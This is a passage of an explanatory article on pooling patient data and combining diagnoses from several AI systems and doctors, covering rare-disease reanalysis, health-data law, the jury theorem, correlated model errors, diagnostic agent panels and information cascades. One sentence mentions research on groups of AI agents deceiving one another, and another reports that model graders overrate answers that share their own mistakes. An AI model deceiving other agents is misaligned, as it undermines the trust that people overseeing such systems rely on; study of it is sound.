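The experts spent an average of 43 minutes on each family's patient, or about 4,300 hours in total. That is eight and a half hours for each of the 506 diagnoses, which seems a small amount of time for families who had often waited many years. But the study had no comparison group. Local teams would presumably have solved some of the 506 cases without the consortium, just as the consortium's method would have found at least 114 of the 249 diagnoses that local teams made first.

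Laurie and colleagues also worked out why earlier analyses had missed the answers. Of 461 small variants, 67 were in genes that the standard catalogue of genetic diseases added only after the project began in 2018. For another 117, the entry in ClinVar, a public database of what variants do, was new or had changed. In 70 cases, ClinVar already listed the variant as harmful, but the patient's symptoms hadn't seemed to fit. Only the project's own experts classified the other 207. Newer methods of analysis found another 88 variants of other kinds, such as missing stretches of DNA.

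Direct comparison between patients seems to have played a smaller part. Only 21 of the harmful variants appeared in more than one unrelated patient, and they accounted for 41 diagnoses. Most of the benefit apparently came from sharing knowledge, expertise and better software. One girl's doctors suspected Rett syndrome, a severe disorder of brain development, and examined the right gene in 2014. But their software used a version of the gene that matters less in the brain, so the variant looked harmless. Almost eight years later, Solve-RD found the variant in the same data, without needing a second patient.

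A diagnosis doesn't necessarily lead to a treatment. Laurie and colleagues found that 73 of the newly diagnosed patients (14.4%) had variants in genes for which a drug or other intervention might help. In one example, two young adults with muscle weakness started the same medicines. One improved by 50% on measures of fatigue-related weakness, but the other hadn't improved after three months.

### Automatic reanalysis

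Solve-RD was mostly a single large effort, but software can repeat the search whenever the public databases change. Talos, a free program from Australian and American institutions, does this every month. *Automated reanalysis of genomic data for rare disease diagnostics at scale* (2026) applied it to 4,735 undiagnosed people and found 241 diagnoses. New links between genes and diseases explained 32% of these, new evidence about particular variants 22%, and better analysis 45%.

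According to Microsoft's *Talos*, an account by two of its developers, an average of 32 days passed between the evidence becoming public and the diagnosis. This average can hardly include everyone, because in one of the account's examples the crucial discovery came a month after the patient's original test, but the patient waited years for the first run of Talos. The 32 days presumably apply to people who were already in the programme when the evidence appeared. They were a minority, because 92% of the diagnoses came from the first run on each group of patients. The remaining 8%, about 19 diagnoses, came from repeating the search over 29 monthly cycles. But the repeats cost only a few cents per group of patients in computing, and on average gave experts only one new variant to review for every 200 patients.

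Few laboratories do anything like this. *Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care* (Rockowitz, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 28 laboratories in which only one had automated any of its reanalysis and 86% relied entirely on doctors to request it. An Australian laboratory now uses Talos on all eligible undiagnosed patients from 2019 onwards, according to VCGS's *Automated reanalysis using Talos*.

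Little of this is AI in the sense of a trained model. Matchmaker Exchange mainly looks up genes in databases, and Centre for Population Genomics' *Talos* describes the program as a set of rules that people can adjust. Boston Children's Hospital has gone further. Rockowitz and colleagues describe language software there that searches doctors' notes every month and converts the symptoms into standard terms. Other software then combines these terms with the DNA data to pick out variants. The system flagged 42 of 2,144 patients, and doctors thought the variant was probably the cause in 33 of them. People still judge the variants, order confirming tests and talk to the families. Talking to the families was sometimes difficult because some of the doctors had left the hospital and some patients were hard to reach.

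### Watching for side effects and outbreaks

Drug regulators have long collected reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients. They compare proportions rather than counts, because a popular drug will have more reports. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 reports on a new drug, or 2%, mention low platelets, compared with 0.5% of the reports on all other drugs. Low platelets then appear four times as often as expected, which is a reason to investigate.

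These reports don't show how many people took the drug without any trouble, and a news story about a side effect can prompt doctors to report more of it. They also depend on a doctor suspecting the drug. The woman's doctors wrote "cause unknown", so they would have had no reason to report her case. A network that searched the records themselves would include her, and it would also show how many patients on the same drug stayed well. Language software might add most by finding reactions that are described in notes but that nobody thought to report.

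Outbreak surveillance compares today's cases with the number expected for the place and season. Suppose each of 300 hospitals raises an alarm when its count of unexplained fevers reaches a level that chance would produce on one day in 100. Together they will raise about three false alarms a day, or more than 1,000 a year. Requiring two particular neighbouring hospitals to raise the alarm on the same day would make a false one less likely, but not as rare as the 1 in 10,000 expected if their counts varied independently, because a cold week or a public holiday affects both.

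### When speed matters

So far the benefit has come mostly from having more cases and better knowledge. Speed is a separate benefit. Suppose it takes 30 days to diagnose a patient. Analysing results and passing them on takes two of those days, and the other 28 are spent waiting for appointments, for biopsies and for bacteria to grow in cultures. If computers made the analysis and communication instant, the diagnosis would still take 28 days, a saving of about 7%. Doubling the speed of those steps would save one day, and any further speedup could save at most one more. Speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part took, a limit engineers call Amdahl's law.

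The information in a shared case can save more time than sending it quickly does. If the woman's case spares the man a ten-day wait for a biopsy, he gets his answer ten days earlier, even if her record takes an hour to arrive.

An outbreak is different because it grows while people wait. If cases double every three days, they multiply by 2^(13/3), or about 20, in 13 days. A warning 13 days earlier would therefore come when there are 50 cases instead of 1,000. If health authorities then take a week to respond, cases grow about fivefold in either scenario, so the later warning still leaves them with about 20 times as many cases. Even the two days from the previous example would mean 37% fewer cases at the time of the warning.

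Machine speed generally helps more when analysis and communication cause more of the delay, and when the harm grows faster in the meantime. It helps little when the delay has other causes or the harm isn't growing.

A rare drug reaction falls in between. Every day of delay exposes more patients, but their number grows steadily rather than doubling. The evidence also accumulates only as fast as people take the drug. If 1,000 patients start it each day across the network, reaching 300,000 takes 300 days, however fast the computers are. Connecting ten times as many hospitals would cut this to 30 days.

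Monthly searches of stored DNA already provide most of the benefit of daily ones. *Diagnostic performance of automated, streamlined, daily updated exome analysis* describes a programme that repeated the search every day from 2019 to 2021 and diagnosed 31 patients. The diagnoses came an average of 1.2 years after the first analysis, largely because researchers first had to discover the diseases. Searching daily instead of monthly would shorten that wait by about two weeks on average, or 3%.

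Early warnings also rest on less evidence. A cluster of 50 cases is harder to distinguish from chance, or from a change in how a hospital records fevers, than a cluster of 1,000. For a fast-growing epidemic, many false alarms may be acceptable if each leads only to a phone call and some extra tests, but they would be much harder to justify if each closed a hospital ward.

### Records and consent

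All of this requires comparable records. One hospital may write "low platelets", another "thrombocytopenia", and a third may give only the platelet count. Some symptoms may not be recorded at all, and software cannot use those to match patients. Solve-RD used a standard vocabulary for symptoms, but the number of terms per patient still ranged from 0 to 74, with a median of six, and the DNA data came from 28 different laboratory kits. Laurie and colleagues say that this unevenness made it harder to identify harmful variants with confidence.

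The records often aren't in one place. Rockowitz and colleagues point out that the testing laboratory usually keeps a patient's raw DNA data, while the hospital has the up-to-date symptoms. Boston Children's had to arrange for laboratories to send the data back before it could start.

Consent rates matter more for matching than for most research. If half of all patients agree to share their records, a study of averages still has half its data. But a match needs both patients, and the chance that both agreed is only a quarter. At 90% agreement, it is 81%. This is a strong argument for including patients unless they object, as the Australian laboratory does with its monthly searches, but a weaker one when the record goes to strangers in another country. In Cameron's case, the researchers asked his parents again before they sent Pujol more details.

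### The law in Europe and the United States

Solve-RD had to overcome legal and practical obstacles to share data across borders, according to Bio-IT World's *Pan-European Genomic Reanalysis Effort Yields Over 500 Diagnoses* (2025). The European Union has since passed a law, the European Health Data Space, that is meant to make such exchanges routine. According to the European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*, the law covers primary use, in which records are shared when a patient needs care in another country, and secondary use, for research, policy and regulation. It also creates a single market for electronic record systems, which should help with differences in record formats.

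The law took effect in March 2025, but hospitals can't rely on most of it yet. The main requirements on secondary use don't apply until March 2029, according to Sidley's *Navigating the European Health Data Space Regulation* (2025), and Digital Policy Alert's *Specific provisions of the European Health Data Space Regulation* lists others that start in March 2031. In April 2026, the European Commission was still setting rules for how the system's governing board would work, in its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/771* (2026). Searching other people's records to find a patient like the man with the rash would presumably count as secondary use, so European hospitals may have to wait until 2029 for a common legal way to do it.

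The American equivalent, the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), is already running. It connects existing health information networks under one set of rules, as a 2016 law required, according to *Data Liquidity, Affordability, and Access*, a history by ASTP/ONC, the technology office of the US health department (HHS). HHS's June 2026 press release, *ONC Strengthens TEFCA One Billion Health Records Exchanged*, says that traffic grew from 10 million records to more than 1 billion in less than a year. But ASTP/ONC's earlier *TEFCA, America's National Interoperability Network, Reaches Nearly 500 Million Health Records Exchanged* (2026) dates the 10 million figure to January 2025, which would mean the growth took about 17 months. HHS has also hired a contractor to check that members follow the rules, and says it will refer suspected fraud to investigators.

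But the number of records exchanged doesn't show how many helped with a diagnosis. *TEFCA Expansion Signals Heightened Federal Scrutiny of Health Information Sharing* (Maitland, 2026) describes the framework as a way for providers to get a patient's records wherever they originated. This would help the man's doctors find out which medicines he took last year. To find the woman, they would need to search by drug and symptoms among patients whose names they don't know. That is a different service, and it raises harder questions about privacy. The federal government doesn't require membership, though states and insurers can, so even a search of the whole network would miss any hospital that hadn't joined.

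## Combining several opinions on one patient

If the law or incompatible records stop the man's hospital from looking for a second patient, it can still ask other AI systems to diagnose the first. Doctors benefit from asking colleagues for second opinions in the same way. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) combined diagnoses that physicians had made independently on an online case platform. Groups as small as two were more accurate than individual physicians, and accuracy rose further in groups of up to nine. Groups of nonspecialists were also more accurate than individual specialists on cases in the specialists' fields.

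An extra opinion from a program costs very little, so a network could collect a hundred. Their value depends mainly on whether the systems make different mistakes.

### The jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. His jury theorem, in its simplest form, has three premises:

1. The question has two possible answers, one of them right.
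2. Every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is more than one half.
3. The voters' errors are independent, so learning that one voter is wrong about a case says nothing about whether another is.

If all three conditions hold, the majority of an odd number of voters is right more often than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

Suppose that five systems answer the question "Did the drug cause the man's rash?" and that each gets 80% of such questions right. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

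10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 ≈ 0.942

So the panel is right 94% of the time, and its error rate is 6% instead of 20%.

The second premise also matters. If the reaction is so unusual that each system recognises it only 40% of the time, the majority of five will be right only 32% of the time, and adding more systems will make the majority less accurate. Voting can also be a poor choice when some systems are more accurate than others. If one system is right 95% of the time and the other four 70%, the majority is right 90% of the time, so the hospital would do better to ask the best system alone, if it knew which one that was.

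### What shared errors do to a panel

The third premise is the hardest to meet. All five systems read the same notes about the man, so a wrong start date for the drug may mislead all five. They may also have learned medicine from the same textbooks and websites. None of them has information about the woman, whose case would help more than any number of extra opinions on the man's.

Suppose that on half the cases all five systems simply share one answer, which is right 80% of the time, and that on the other half they err independently. The majority is then right in

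0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.942 = 0.871

or 87% of cases. That is still better than one system, but the error rate is twice what the theorem promised. A thousand systems of this kind could never get past 90%, because on half the cases they would still amount to one opinion.

The same problem arises when systems give estimates that somebody averages, such as the probability that the drug is responsible. If *n* estimates each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average is σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. The average of *m* independent estimates has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent estimates:

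*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation *r* | 5 systems | 20 systems | 100 systems | Upper limit (1/*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If the errors of a hundred systems have a correlation of 0.3, combining their opinions is about as useful as combining those of three independent systems. Five systems whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are slightly more useful than that, so a hospital gains more from finding a few systems that make different mistakes than from adding many with similar ones.

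### How similar the models' errors are

Language models seem to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random from the three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

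Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed on more errors. More accurate models also agreed on more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In one extreme case, models from Google and a company called Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. A hospital that rents the best model from each of five companies may therefore get much less variety than it expects.

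These percentages show how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They don't show how often both are wrong on the same question, so they aren't the *r* in the formula. On a yes-or-no question, only how often both are wrong matters, since there is just one wrong answer to choose. Diagnosis has many possible wrong answers, so both measures matter. If two of five systems are right about the man, the right answer gets the most votes when the other three each suggest something different, but loses when those three agree on the same wrong diagnosis.

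The comparison with chance also exaggerates the problem somewhat. Exam questions often include one especially tempting wrong answer, which people fall for as well. Some answer keys are probably wrong too, so two models that both answer correctly would be marked as making the same error. This would inflate agreement most among the most accurate models, because such questions make up a larger share of their errors.

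Even so, the overlap matters when one model checks another. Kim, Garg and colleagues also used models to grade other models' answers. The graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake. A hospital that has a second model check the first would get false reassurance when both make the same mistake.

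### Mixed groups of doctors and AI

Doctors make different mistakes from language models, so they can be worth including even when they are less accurate. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 written cases and about 40,000 diagnoses that physicians on the same online platform had given for them. The researchers asked five language models for their five most likely diagnoses in each case. Software then translated everyone's answers into standard medical terms, so that two names for one disease would count as the same answer.

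To combine the lists, they gave a diagnosis one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third place, and so on. They multiplied these points by a weight based on how accurate that source had been on other cases. Suppose two models and a doctor, with equal weights, diagnose the man with the rash. One model puts a blood infection first, the other a virus, and the doctor an autoimmune disease, but all three put a drug reaction second. The drug reaction gets 1.5 points and each of the others gets 1, so the drug reaction wins even though none of the three ranked it first.

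Four of the five models did better than the average physician, and all five combined did better than 85% of physicians. Yet adding a physician to any of the models, or to all five, improved the results further. Adding a good model to a group of physicians also helped more than adding another physician.

The reason was that physicians and models missed different cases. The models' lists lacked the right diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. A typical physician named it in 30% to 38% of those, usually ranking it first, so a physician could supply a diagnosis the model had missed in at least one in ten of all cases. Physicians missed the right diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models named it in 31% to 51% of those.

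A group of models by itself was less impressive. Its combined list had the right diagnosis in the top five more often than any single model's list did, but its first choice was only about as accurate as the best model's. Combining models therefore seems more useful for suggesting possibilities to a doctor than for replacing her decision.

The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones probably leave fewer errors for doctors to correct. The doctors also gave their answers without seeing the models' lists. A radiologist who checks a report drafted by software, as at Northwestern Medicine, isn't giving an independent opinion in this sense. To get the benefit that Zöller and colleagues measured, a hospital would have to collect its doctors' answers before showing them the software's, which would take up some of the time the software was meant to save.

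### Microsoft's panel

A panel doesn't need several models. In MAI-DxO, which Microsoft built with advice from physicians, one language model plays five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after every finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could disprove it.
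- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the tests exist and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After debating, the panel agrees to ask the patient questions, order tests or, if it is certain enough, give a diagnosis. If it asks questions or orders tests, it debates again with the new information.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The panel, which ran on OpenAI's o3, started with two or three sentences about the patient. A second model had the full case and revealed a finding only when the panel requested it. If the panel ordered a test that the real doctors had never done, this model made up a plausible result. A third model judged the final diagnosis.

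| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The comparison with physicians isn't fair. The 21 physicians were all generalists, and the journal chooses its cases because they are hard. The physicians could not use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, partly because the answers were online. They also couldn't refer the patient to a specialist, as a family doctor normally would. They spent an average of 12 minutes on a case, though they had no time limit. They saw only the 56 newest cases, while the table gives the software's results for all 304, but this made little difference because the software did slightly better on the newer ones. Nori and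 colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and add that none of the patients were healthy, so the test couldn't show how often the panel would diagnose a healthy person with a disease.

The comparison with o3 alone is more informative about panels. The unbudgeted panel scored 3.3 percentage points higher, which was not a statistically significant gain, although its tests cost 40% less. The gain was significant only when several panels worked separately and another panel chose the best of their answers. Panels helped weaker models more, and the average gain across models from various companies was 11 points.

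When one model plays five roles, they all share its gaps in knowledge, so the jury theorem gives little reason to expect much benefit from combining their opinions. The roles probably help by making the model do things it would otherwise skip. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 focused on a harmful reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The five-role panel considered poisons available in a hospital in its first round, asked the patient about them, and confirmed the answer at a cost of $795. A good checklist might have achieved the same result without a debate.

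### Panels in other tests

In *GraphDx*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found less benefit when they ran MAI-DxO with three other models on two sets of 200 cases. The panel succeeded less often than the same model alone in five of the six comparisons, and its tests cost more in five of the six. The worst result was with Llama 3.3 on real hospital records, where success fell from 50% to 31%. The researchers suggest that weaker models cannot manage the debate and that messy real notes confuse the panel. They were promoting a rival system and had little reason to get the best out of MAI-DxO, but their results conflict with Microsoft's claim that the panel improves models from many companies.

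*CDPR* (Peng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested three other medical panels on about 3,200 hospital cases in which the software had to choose its own tests. The panels averaged 38% to 40% correct diagnoses. Three sizes of Qwen3, a general-purpose model, scored between 34% and 42%, and GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, scored 45%. The smallest Qwen3 had the highest average, 47%, after the researchers trained it to choose informative and cheap tests, but it did clearly worse than GPT-5.4 on one of the three sets of cases.

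This suggests that training one model well can do more than having several deliberate, but it isn't a clean test of panels, because Peng and colleagues don't state which model the panels ran on. The panels may have improved a weak model without matching the strong ones. Peng and colleagues also argue that deliberation makes diagnosis more expensive, because each round tends to lead to more tests. Their figures hardly show this, since the panels spent $51 to $62 per patient and the two larger Qwen3 models spent $53 and $63.

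Panels are slower. In *ConfAgents*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave medical exam questions to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. A single call took 2 seconds and got 49% right, while one kind of panel took 98 seconds and got 61%, and another took 113 seconds and got 59%. Two minutes would add almost nothing to the ten-day wait for a biopsy faced by the man with the rash, but it would be far too long for a radiologist who spends 45 seconds on each report.

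Their remedy is to call the panel only when the first model is unsure. The software examines similar questions with known answers and finds the score that the right answer reaches in, say, 90% of them. For a new patient, it keeps every diagnosis that reaches this score. If only one does, it accepts that diagnosis. If several do, it calls specialist agents that search a medical manual. In the main experiment, this method took 9 seconds per question with GPT-4o and got 80% right, about the same as the best conventional panel, which took 57 seconds.

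In the same experiment, most of the panels' advantage was available without a panel. The panels scored between 75% and 80%, compared with 57% for a single call. But when the researchers added a few solved examples to the single call, it scored 72% and still took about a second. When they asked GPT-4o the same question several times and took the most common answer, the score was only 50%, as one might expect if repeated runs of one model mostly repeat its mistakes.

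### Whether communication helps

Panels have several systems work on a problem and also let them communicate, and the effects of each are worth separating. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with several multi-agent arrangements, all with the same total computing budget. In one arrangement, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, discussed the task with one another, or did both.

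The effect depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, separate agents did 57% better than a single agent, and agents with a coordinator did 81% better. Most of that gain came from dividing the work, and the rest from communication. When agents had to find information across many websites, separate agents did 35% worse than one agent, but those that talked to each other did 9% better. In planning tasks from the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every group did worse than one agent, by 70% without communication and by 39% to 50% with it. For some technical computer tasks, separate agents did slightly better than one, while a coordinator made the result 19% worse.

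Diagnosis probably involves some of each. One agent can read the scan while another checks the man's medicines, but which test to order next depends on the result of the last one. Adding agents also tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. This would fit the small gain from Microsoft's panel, since o3 alone got 79% of those cases right. But none of the six sets of tasks was medical, and the statistical model behind the 45% threshold explains only about 37% of the variation in performance. The study also provides little evidence about the jury theorem, because the separate agents didn't vote.

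Adding more agents eventually stops being worth the extra computing. In software development tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent processed the least text in groups of about eight, and more in larger groups. This measures computing use rather than the quality of the software, and eight may not be the best group size for other tasks.

In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the AI company Anthropic studied how groups of its own models cooperate, compete and deceive one another. One experiment was a larger test of communication, in which 45 agents searched 15 pieces of open-source software for security flaws. Each had its own computer, and they shared a forum where they could divide up the work and review each other's findings. Another agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, the researchers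 also ran agents that couldn't communicate, and assigned each one a part of the software to search.

The communicating agents found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21. But the communicating agents also processed about four times as much text (27 million tokens, or word fragments, compared with 6.5 million), and they could search anywhere, while the separate agents had to stay within the core code. About half of the flaws the communicating agents found were outside that code. Within it, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in flaws found per token. Communication helped the agents specialise, build tools and choose where to look, but the experiment can't show how much of the difference this caused.

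Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the 45 communicating agents missed 9 of the 21 that the separate agents found. The two groups had different instructions, which may explain why they made different mistakes even though they used the same model. A hospital network could easily do the same by giving some of its systems different starting points, such as "assume that a drug caused this" or "assume that it's an infection".

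Agents can divide up a search for flaws more easily than the diagnosis of one patient, because every real flaw counts, whatever the other agents find. The same is true of searching hospital records for a second patient like the man. Diagnosing him is harder to divide up because the systems have to agree on one answer. Anthropic found that coordination became much more difficult when agents depended on one another's work. Swarms of agents given 12 hours to build a computer game all produced bad games, whether they had a chief executive, fixed roles or neither. Some of the newer models avoided conflicts mainly by hardly working together.

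A network should probably collect each system's opinion, and the doctor's, before any of them sees the others. They can discuss the case afterwards, and one of them may well notice a detail the rest missed. But once they have seen each other's answers, their agreement is weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right, because some of them may have followed the first answer.

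## How rapid exchange can produce early and wrong agreement

Following an earlier answer is often sensible, because ignoring it throws away information from the evidence another system has examined. But if every system reasons this way, a large group can repeat a mistake made by its first two members.

### Information cascades

An information cascade is a run of decisions in which each decider follows earlier decisions and ignores its own evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, 1992) and Banerjee (*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, 1992) worked out the theory independently.

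In one of Banerjee's examples, 100 people choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, all equally reliable, and 99 of the tips favour B. The one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's tip cancels out the first person's, so she goes by the initial odds and also picks A. She would have picked A whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position. All 100 people eat at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

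Hospitals could make the same mistake. Suppose their AI systems decide in turn whether the blood pressure drug destroys platelets. Each system's evidence comes from its own patients and points to the right answer 70% of the time, independently of the others' evidence. Both answers are equally likely at the start. Each system sees the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them, and follows its own evidence if the two sides are balanced.

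1. The first system follows its own evidence.
2. The second does too. If its evidence agrees with the first verdict, there is no conflict, and if it disagrees, the two sides are balanced.
3. If the first two verdicts match, they outweigh the third system's evidence, so it repeats them whatever its own patients show. Its verdict therefore adds no information, and every later system is in the same position.
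4. If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out, and the third system starts afresh as if it were the first.

The first two systems are both right with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09. Otherwise the process starts again, with the same odds for the next two. So the chance that the group locks onto the wrong answer is

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.155

or 15.5%, however many systems follow. On average the group locks in after three or four verdicts, and the evidence of all the later systems goes to waste. A thousand systems deciding in turn are about as reliable as a majority of five that decide independently. If 101 systems decided independently, their majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. A doctor who sees a hundred identical verdicts will probably feel sure of the answer, but if they came from a cascade, she should be only about 85%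 sure.

The result depends on what systems do when the evidence is balanced. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume they toss a coin, which makes the second verdict less informative. The group then ends up wrong 24.7% of the time, hardly better than a single system's 30%. Banerjee has decision-makers follow their own evidence in a tie, an assumption he chose to minimize herding.

Putting the best system first makes the group less accurate. If the first system is right 75% of the time and the others 70%, the second should follow the first even when its own evidence disagrees, and so should every later system. The group is then right 75% of the time, whereas it would be right 84.5% of the time if every system were right 70% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that the least accurate should ideally go first. They can't easily see how people would adopt this order by themselves, but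 a network could simply set it.

Fast communication makes cascades more likely because it leaves less time to form an independent judgment before seeing what others concluded. When doctors learned of a suspected side effect from a journal months later, many had already formed a view from their own patients. In a network that delivers every verdict within seconds, only the first system is sure to decide without seeing another system's verdict.

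Medical fads are older than computers. Bikhchandani and colleagues discuss tonsil removal, which surgeons performed more or less routinely on millions of children without support from controlled studies. In England in 1938, the rate of the operation was half the national average in some regions and three times the average in others, and only differences in medical opinion seemed to explain this. Cascades would produce such a pattern if doctors in each region copied a few early ones. But doctors who trained together might also share an opinion without copying anyone's decisions.

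### Passing on the evidence

The lock-in disappears if the systems share their evidence as well as their verdicts. Suppose the first two systems have misleading evidence and the next three have accurate evidence. If they share only verdicts, all five get it wrong. If they also share evidence, the third system still gives the wrong verdict, because two of the three findings are misleading, but later systems can see its evidence. The fourth system then has two findings on each side and follows its own, and the fifth has three to two in favour of the right answer. As more systems report, the chance that the group is wrong falls towards zero.

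Sharing the evidence behind a conclusion may take little more than a longer message. "The drug is safe" could become "the drug is probably safe, but two of our 1,000 patients lost platelets". Each report would also need to specify which patients it is based on, or the next system might count the same two patients again every time another system repeated the finding.

Even occasional outside evidence helps, because a cascade is always based on little evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated what happens when each decider has evidence that is right 75% of the time and tosses a coin in a tie. By the 1,000th decision, the group has settled on the right answer 81% of the time. If somebody publishes an average of one extra piece of evidence per 1,000 decisions, no better than each decider's own, this rises to 86%. With ten pieces, it rises to 98%. So a hospital network that has reached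 the wrong verdict on a drug might need only a few independent checks to correct it, if the systems take them into account.

### Whether sparser networks do better

In practice, the evidence hospitals gather often depends on what they decide, whereas in the cascade model they gather it regardless. If every hospital stops using the blood pressure drug because of a false alarm, no one will find out that it was safe, even if they share all their data.

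Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), argues that researchers can be better off knowing less about each other's results. He imagines four medical researchers choosing between an established treatment and a new one. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, so only the last two try it. The new treatment is better, but both trials happen to go slightly against it. Each such result has a 40% probability if the new treatment is better and a 60% probability if it is worse.

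After all four researchers have heard about both trials, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody now expects the new treatment to be better, so nobody tries it again. The chance of two such misleading results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, her estimate would have been 56%, and she would have run another trial that might have corrected the mistake.

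Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each arrangement 10,000 times. The researchers either formed a ring and heard only from their two neighbours, formed a ring in which one member was also in contact with everyone, as a famous teaching hospital might be, or all heard from each other. The ring found the better treatment most often. The fully connected group found it least often but was the fastest. When he tested every possible network of three to six researchers, those with fewer links were again generally slower and more reliable. In a sparse network, a run of unlucky results with the better treatment reaches only a few members, and the others keep trying it.

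In the same year, David Lazer and Allan Friedman reached a similar conclusion from a simulation in which agents searched for good answers to a complicated problem and could copy neighbours who had found better ones. Agents in well-connected groups improved quickly, but soon everyone in the group had the same fairly good answer. Poorly connected groups kept searching and eventually did better.

Experiments with people have given mixed results. In 2012 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had groups of 16 people search online for the best solution to a problem. The better-connected groups did better, even though this kind of problem should have favoured poorly connected ones. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) offers a possible explanation for such conflicting results. In its experiment, also with networks of 16 people, people in tightly clustered networks gathered more diverse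 information but produced less diverse theories. The effect of more contact may therefore depend on whether a group lacks facts or ideas. For a diagnostic network, this is another reason to share findings more freely than diagnoses.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) finds that Zollman's result holds only in narrow conditions. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with larger differences, using groups of ten researchers who each made 1,000 trials per round. When the new treatment worked 51% of the time, the ring's advantage over the fully connected group was less than two percentage points, and at 52.5% and above there was no advantage. The advantage also shrank when researchers gathered more data in each round, because misleading results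 became rarer.

The ring's advantage in accuracy also shrank in larger groups, while the ring became extremely slow. With 100 researchers and the original 0.1-point difference, the fully connected group found the better treatment in 99.12% of simulations and the ring in 100%. But the fully connected group took 20 rounds on average, while the ring took 1,977. If a round lasted a month, the fully connected group would need less than two years and the ring about 165.

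Rosenstock and colleagues did find the effect where learning is hard, which means small groups, little data and treatments that are nearly equally good. A network of 300 hospitals comparing two common treatments is probably outside this range, but the same network may be inside it when studying a reaction that affects 1 patient in 100,000, since most hospitals will have no cases to report. Even then, cutting links between hospitals seems an odd remedy, because it withholds data when data is scarce. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that a group can avoid giving up too early in other ways, such as having some stubborn members or agreeing in advance how much data it needs to settle the question.

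### When each system has a different fact

These models assume that systems reason perfectly from whatever information they receive. Real AI agents may fail to share what they know or ignore what other agents tell them.

Suppose that four systems discuss the man with the rash. All of them know that he has a fever and that his wife has just had the flu. Three of them each know something the others don't: one has the pharmacy record that shows the new drug, another knows that his platelets were normal before he took it, and the third has read about the woman. The facts they all know suggest an infection. They will reach the right answer only if each of the three brings up what it knows and the others give it enough weight. Problems like this are called hidden profiles, and groups of people often fail to solve them because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

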